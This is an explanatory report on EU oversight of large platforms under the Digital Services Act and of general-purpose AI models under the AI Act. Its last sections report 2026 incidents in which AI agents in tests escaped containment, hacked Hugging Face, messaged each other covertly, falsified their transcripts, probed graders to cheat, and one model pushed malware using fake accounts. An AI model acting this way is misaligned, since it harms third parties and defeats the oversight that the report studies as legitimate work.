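Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several versions of its recommender system must let users switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires at least one version that does not rely on profiling. These duties look easy to audit, because anyone can change the setting and see what happens.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors of the biggest social media platforms tested compliance with Article 27(3) differently in the first round of audits. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and reported that the user's choice influenced them. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommender systems to determine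 whether the options had worked throughout the year.

Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted limits in the evidence, while other platforms got positive ones despite similar difficulties. A regulator that counted negative conclusions would therefore have penalised TikTok because its auditor was candid. Strictly, an auditor that lacks evidence should give no conclusion, since a negative one means the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform broke the rule.

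YouTube's test was better than checking that the button exists, but EY did not report how much the recommendations changed. An auditor who looks only for some difference would pass a setting that has almost no effect. Suppose an auditor creates 200 test accounts that watch only football, then turns off personalisation on half of them. If football drops from 70% of those accounts' recommendations to 65%, the setting has an effect, but hardly any user would notice it. If football drops to 8%, the same share as on a brand-new account, the setting probably works.

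Solarova and colleagues propose simulated users of this kind, partly because an auditor can rerun them as the algorithm changes. Simulated users also reduce the need to trust what the platform says about itself. In earlier research that the paper cites, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos seen by accounts that had never posted a comment.

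### Results of the published rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the results of both full rounds, though some of the audits it covers are KPMG's own.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| No overall opinion | 11% | 9% |
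| Positive conclusions on separate duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The last three rows add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on a duty one year and reaches no conclusion on it the next, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore not reflect better compliance.

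In 2025, platforms did worst on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15% the year before. They gave no negative conclusions on recommender systems, although they often wanted platforms to explain better how their algorithms weigh different factors.

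Auditors also declined to conclude on several duties that matter a great deal to the public:

| Duty | Platforms with no conclusion, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Giving researchers access to public data | 24% |
| Assessing systemic risks | 18% |
| Reducing systemic risks | 17% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 15% |
| Protecting minors | 14% |

Systemic risks are broad harms that a service may cause or worsen, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The usual reason for declining was that the Commission was already investigating the platform.

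Changes in audit results can be hard to interpret. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025, with the same auditor. Wikipedia's compliance may have got worse or its auditor may have got stricter, and it is impossible to tell which from the audit opinions alone.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, before the 2026 round was complete. They report that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across the whole site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

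### How X dealt with a critical audit

FTI also carried out the first audit of X, formerly Twitter. Such an audit begins with a written agreement that sets out the duties to check, the timetable and a procedure for disputes. The platform then gives the auditor a description of its controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI concluded that X had broken its duties on systemic risk. X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. It claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but did not produce that assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider whether leaving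 the posts up could also cause harm. No other auditor in that round gave a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

The full report goes to the Commission and the national authority for digital services. The platform has a month to adopt an "implementation report" on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It can refuse to follow them if it gives reasons. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must publish the audit three months after its completion but can remove confidential information from the public version.

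X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, the uncertain meaning of the rules and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It replaced FTI with BDO for the second round of audits.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The coalition advises that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, and BDO did so. As Albert points out, X could have predicted this. A platform that dislikes a critical audit can apparently hire a firm whose professional guidance favours withholding such conclusions.

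BDO's remaining conclusions were all positive or positive with comments. KPMG reports that X still got a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason. The delegated regulation provides for a negative overall opinion only where at least one separate conclusion is negative, so X's negative opinion seems to be a mistake. It also makes X look worse than Facebook in a table of overall opinions, although their auditors reacted to the same problem in different ways.

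### Audits and fines compared

By 9 December 2026, the Commission had fined platforms a total of €870 million under the Act, according to Scott (2026) in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. It fined X €120 million, AliExpress €550 million and Temu €200 million. By December 2025, X and AliExpress had each been through two rounds of audits, but Temu had not published any.

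The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025 for a misleading verification badge, a deficient public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. It had been investigating these matters since 2023. BDO did not judge them in its report, which came out days before the fine, because of the investigation. FTI's warnings about systemic risk concerned a part of the case that the Commission had not yet decided.

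The Commission fined AliExpress, an online marketplace, over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, its auditor, KPMG, had declined to conclude whether AliExpress properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, again because of a Commission investigation. KPMG recommended a clearer policy on when AliExpress should assess the risks of a new feature before launching it. This was sensible advice, but the Commission could not have learned from it whether shoppers could still buy dangerous goods.

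| | X | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens its investigation | December 2023 | March 2024 |
| First audit | FTI warns about systemic risk | KPMG reaches no conclusion on systemic risk |
| Next step by the platform | Replaces FTI with BDO | Also changes auditors |
| Fine | Badge, advertising archive and researchers' access | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products |

The Commission opened both investigations before the first audits were finished, so the audits did not prompt them, though they may have supplied evidence later. Albert notes that the Commission's decisions rest on its own legal findings, but leaves open whether the Commission still uses FTI's work in the undecided part of the case against X. The delegated regulation describes audits as one of several sources for regulators.

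The Commission also questions platforms directly. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Systemic risk was the most common subject, followed by recommender systems. Yet auditors had just completed a round with no negative conclusions on recommender systems. The auditors' conclusions may be compatible with the Commission's concerns, because auditors check whether a platform offers and explains its settings, while the Commission can also ask whether the algorithm harms people.

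### Benchmarks, paperwork and silence

Critics object that platforms help set the criteria they are audited against, because the auditor has to base its criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Suppose a marketplace considers itself compliant if it deals with 90% of reports about illegal goods within ten days. The auditor can confirm that the marketplace meets this benchmark and still think ten days is far too slow. An auditor who considers a platform compliant by the platform's own benchmarks but has remarks about them should conclude "positive with comments", which counts as a pass.

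The Commission's rules partly address this by having auditors design their methods without the platform's influence and letting them draw on official guidelines and court rulings when they comment on a benchmark. FTI's audit of Pornhub shows that an auditor can reject a platform's reasoning outright. But an auditor has to be quite confident to do that when the law's only standard is that measures must be "appropriate and proportionate".

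More precise guidance helps auditors. In the first round of audits, EY accepted Facebook users' self-declared age as the basis for deciding who was a minor under the ban on targeted advertising. In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on protecting minors, which say that platforms should not rely on self-declared age alone. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) suggested that platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks and explain any departures, but said it remained to be seen how far they would. Most platforms now compare their practices with the guidelines, so auditors have a benchmark that the platforms did not write. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards may not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms.

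A second complaint is that auditors spend too much time on documents. Albert found that auditors assessing systemic risk mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a countermeasure. A platform with good documentation could pass such a check while still hosting a great deal of illegal content.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors examine samples of real content from both before and after moderation. Suppose users upload 10,000 posts, of which 200 are illegal, and moderators remove 150 of those. An auditor who samples only the remaining posts would find that only about 0.5% are illegal. With both samples, the auditor could also estimate that the platform misses a quarter of illegal posts.

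Auditors can reply that they already do more than read files. KPMG found that on most platforms, auditors checked internal controls, examined compliance directly or did both, depending on the duty. For recommender systems, no platform's controls were good enough to rely on alone. However, some reports do not consistently state how the auditor tested each duty, so readers can't tell whether a pass was based on thorough or superficial testing.

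The auditors' refusal to give conclusions during Commission investigations is harder to defend. They say the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. But reasonable assurance does not require certainty, so an auditor could give a conclusion on the evidence it has and say that the Commission may know more. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows these refusals. Albert adds that the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

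If the practice continues, the Commission will not have the auditors' judgement on a duty while it investigates that duty, which can take years. It could amend the delegated regulation to require auditors to reach a conclusion based on whatever evidence they can obtain. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act is working, including the role of outside groups in enforcing it.

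## The EU's oversight of general-purpose AI models

The European Commission also supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, usually with help from an outside evaluator, and report to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test the models itself and fine the developers. By early December it was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic.

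### The developer's own duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has light duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission should hear about a model while it is still in training.

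Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike a high-risk system, the model needs no conformity assessment, and nobody outside the company has to approve it before release.

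### The safety framework and the model report

The Act gives little detail about how to carry out these duties. Independent experts spent nine months drafting a voluntary code that provides it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic risks in its chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it offers less legal protection than a harmonised standard.

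A company that signs must first write a safety framework, which describes how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that can find common flaws in ordinary software, and the next, models that can break into a well-defended company by themselves. The framework also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when the company will reach the next one. The company may continue to develop or sell a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

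The company sets its own tiers and margin, much as online platforms write their own benchmarks. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also no longer included numerical performance indicators. A framework is easy to write, since METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a free template. The AI Office can therefore learn more from the second document, the model report, which describes what the company found when it applied the framework to a particular model.

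The model report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It includes all test results relevant to those risks, descriptions of how the company ran and scored the tests, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The Code sets these deadlines:

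| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before release |
| Model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval, and normally at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
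| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose the grading software wrongly marked dangerous answers as harmless in 10% of cases. Five samples would contain none of these errors 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), but 50 samples would miss them less than 1% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for important tests.

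The public sees much less, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the summaries as a significant improvement, because several companies had not released any safety framework.

### When an outsider has to test the model

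Under the Code, a company must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exemptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to the same systemic risk, compared with a reference model.
2. The company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified.

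The first exemption requires that the reference model either predate the Code or have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, or differ in any known way that could increase the risk. This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A developer's new flagship should not qualify if it is more capable than anything the developer has sold before, as it usually will be.

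A company that uses the second exemption must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company that uses either exemption must justify it in its model report. The Office would be wise to ask which evaluators the company approached and what it offered them, because a company could also fail to find an evaluator by offering too little time or access.

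The evaluators should get access to much more than the public product. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples from the Code, including the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works), its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators need this version because if a model refuses every question about making a virus, they learn little about what it could do if somebody removed the refusals.

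After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators may find problems that the first ones missed, but customers will already be using the model.

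### The dispute over outside evaluation

The first draft of the Code called for enough independent testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators (The Decoder, *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*). Industry objected as the drafting continued. In March 2025, Soder and Oueslati defended the requirement in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper for the European think tank interface. They argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

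They pointed out that companies testing their own models have great freedom to choose methods that tilt the results. The EU already requires third-party assessment of syringes and boilers. They also thought that third-party assessment of AI models would benefit small European firms, because a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model can rarely make the developer prove that the model is safe.

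One argument against requiring external assessments was the shortage of assessors. If every release depended on the few hundred specialists in the field, developers might have to wait or settle for someone less competent. Soder and Oueslati replied that a firm requirement would persuade new organisations to enter the field. That is plausible, but it would take time, and their proposed exemption would cover companies that could not find an assessor in the meantime.

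Another objection was the risk of leaks. An evaluator may learn about an unreleased product or a way to make a weapon, and each additional person with access increases that risk. Soder and Oueslati proposed that the AI Office accredit assessors whom companies could trust with sensitive information. They also cited the yearly audits of online platforms, in which outsiders examine sensitive technology. That precedent looks weaker now that those auditors have often declined to reach conclusions on systemic risk.

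The third concern was delay. Soder and Oueslati answered that the cost would be minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. But a developer that has to hold back a finished model for a month while a rival releases one would lose more from the delay than from the fee. A company can avoid much of the delay by looking for an evaluator while the model is still in training, which is presumably why the Code asks for an early search.

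The final text is close to what Soder and Oueslati wanted, since its search period of 20 business days matches their four weeks. But it gives the search only as an example and adds the exemption for similarly safe models. They also wanted an independent review of the company's risk management, whereas the final clause covers only tests of the model, so a company could get a sound outside test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

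The Code doesn't set up an accreditation scheme either. The developer chooses the evaluator, normally pays any fee and explains its choice in the model report. The AI Office has since proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their managerial, financial and operational independence from the developer. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. The Office selected participants partly for their experience in testing such models, so some were probably commenting on criteria that it will later apply to them.

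Some evaluators want to go further and work inside the companies. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter proposing that embedded evaluators examine companies' practices and serious incidents as well as their models. Under its conditions, a developer could pay the evaluator an ordinary fee but could not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The AI Office is also seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

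### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models all took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. Until then, the Commission depended on companies' cooperation.

The Commission will usually start by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

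If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Before an evaluation, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

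The Commission then decides what access it needs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because a developer that could read the test questions could train the model to pass them.

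The developer doesn't choose or pay the Commission's experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any owners, staff or resources the expert shares with developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification might leave the Commission with few experienced people to appoint. A developer can give reasons for objecting to an expert, but the Commission decides.

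If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

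The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so when the developer breaches its duties, answers a request for information inadequately, refuses access to its model or fails to carry out required measures. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes that these procedures took effect on 10 August, and its copy of the regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

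### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first requests went to the providers of the most advanced models. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients because their AI agents had broken out of tests over the summer and hacked other organisations. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Euronews reported the inquiries on 14 October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

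The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Because the Office asked for every instance, it may learn of escapes that nobody outside the companies knows about.

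On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings. The Commission can ask further questions or test a model without opening proceedings, but it must open them before it can fine either company for breaking the Act.

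### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case, because the agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (SpringLex, 2024). On this reading, the Act doesn't cover a model that is still being tested, even if it breaks into someone else's computers, and the victim has to rely on other laws, such as those against hacking.

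The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. The Code, which both companies signed, also covers development before a model goes on the market, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

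Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it seems hard to apply to a model that attacks a real company during a test. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither developer meant its agents to attack anyone. The Commission would have to argue that the exception also covers a test that leaves the laboratory by accident.

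The Commission may have a better argument that does not depend on whether the law covers the test that went wrong. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a company to update its report on a model already on sale. The Commission can therefore ask whether the company reconsidered the risks of its released models after the test. It can also ask whether a model that escaped was already on sale, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release.

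If the lawyers are right, the gap is widest for models that a company never sells. A developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months, and the AI Office might be unable to fine the developer for poor containment during that time.

### Why checking changes what a report is worth

Before August 2026, a developer that exaggerated its safeguards in a model report ran little risk, because the AI Office could not make it hand over the evidence. Now the Office can compare the report with the company's records and repeat the important tests. Because the company has already committed itself in writing, a false result is harder to explain away.

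Whether this deters anyone depends on how often the Office checks reports. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would earn an extra €200 million by hiding a bad result and releasing its model a month early. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the Office checks one report in ten and always finds the lie, the expected fine is at most €60 million, which is less than the developer would gain. The Office would have to check more than one report in three to deter the developer with fines alone. The threat of having to withdraw the model would help.

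Checks on a random sample of reports would also tell the Office how far to trust the rest, if the sample is large enough.

This oversight requires enough staff. Before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If a thorough evaluation takes five people two months, and ten of the 40 do nothing else, they could finish 12 evaluations a year. Ten developers updating a report every six months would send 20 updates a year, in addition to reports on new models. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but most of its members work in academia, according to the European Commission, so they can't be full-time inspectors.

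The Office therefore needs to concentrate on reports that look doubtful and a few chosen at random. It also needs specialists in several fields, including biology and cybersecurity.

Computing capacity is the other constraint. Suppose the Office gives a model 500 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt takes two hours. Those 10,000 hours of running time would take just over eight days with 50 attempts running at once, but nearly twelve weeks with five. The Commission can require the developer to provide enough speed and capacity to avoid such delays.

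If the Office ran a copy of the model on its own computers, it would depend less on the developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory just to load. The Office would also have to protect the copy from theft, including by foreign governments. For most tests, it would probably do better to use the developer's machines with logging switched off and send its own engineers to check that the model they are testing is the one the company sells.

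## Two AI incidents of July 2026, investigated from inside and outside

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. This was one of the break-ins behind the Commission's questions. OpenAI investigated the attack itself and also let outside researchers investigate it. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis. Because each incident has an insider's and an outsider's account, a regulator can compare what each investigator was able to find out.

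### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping hackers, to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access.

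Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

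Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it linked them to the break-in, and it told the public on 21 July.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had just called on AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July it reached an agreement with OpenAI to carry out such an investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave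 them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

The investigators received transcripts of the agents' actions, including their "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had restricted access to after the incident, and they had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves.

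By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To check how complete this set was, they took random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

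OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, which suggests that the set included the agents that wrote more than 95% of the messages. A regulator could use the same check whenever a company selects the records that an auditor sees.

The agreement originally provided for only two days. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so this finding depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep helping.

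Many of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though it had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to describe events from the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

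OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators could say whether the cuts affected their conclusions, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important, except where the report notes otherwise. They also changed some wording and emphasis after OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

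A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

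METR's investigators describe the agents in more detail. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. A handful briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for including almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning.

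The accounts also give different motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. The agents could already produce answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not remove the agents' main motive.

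There is a similar conflict over the records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's investigators found false results in at least 96 of their transcripts, although these were small and obvious experiments. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means only that no agent altered an existing log. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably have trusted the transcripts too much.

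OpenAI's report is much better on what happened before and after the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It rebuilt the server and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these missed warnings its headline, so an in-house report can embarrass the company that writes it.

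OpenAI could also examine the main model's training, and found that cheating had become more common as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the transcripts of one test.

The report's more reassuring claims need a separate check. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that agents are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software used in its public products. METR's agreement did not cover either claim.

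### An attack during a British government test

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. It had also not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

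In ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other models therefore took such action in one of their 79 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

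AISI published a first report within a week. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the year's incidents had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. AISI has since worked on its monitoring.

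### Two explanations for better behaviour

The fuller analyses came out on 23 October. AISI (2026) and Anthropic separately studied why the model had pursued the attack. Both investigators had a stake in the findings. AISI had designed and run the test, so it had some reason to focus on the model's faults, while Anthropic had some reason to blame the test. Both were still fairly frank. AISI calls the incident serious and has changed how it runs tests, and Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

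| | OpenAI | METR | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decision | The company's | Agreed with the company | The institute's | The company's |
| Who paid | The company | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | The government | The company |
| Main evidence | Its own systems, staff and training records | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Its own test records and new runs | Transcripts of the nine runs |
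| Who could cut the public version | The company | OpenAI | The institute | The company |
| Days from discovery to main report | 37 | 37 | 87 | 87 |

Unlike METR, AISI could run the scenario again. In August it had not known whether Mythos 5 understood that its target was real. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. So ignorance probably does not explain the attack, unless the model disbelieved AISI.

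AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Those models may have been trained better, or they may have realised more often they were in a test.

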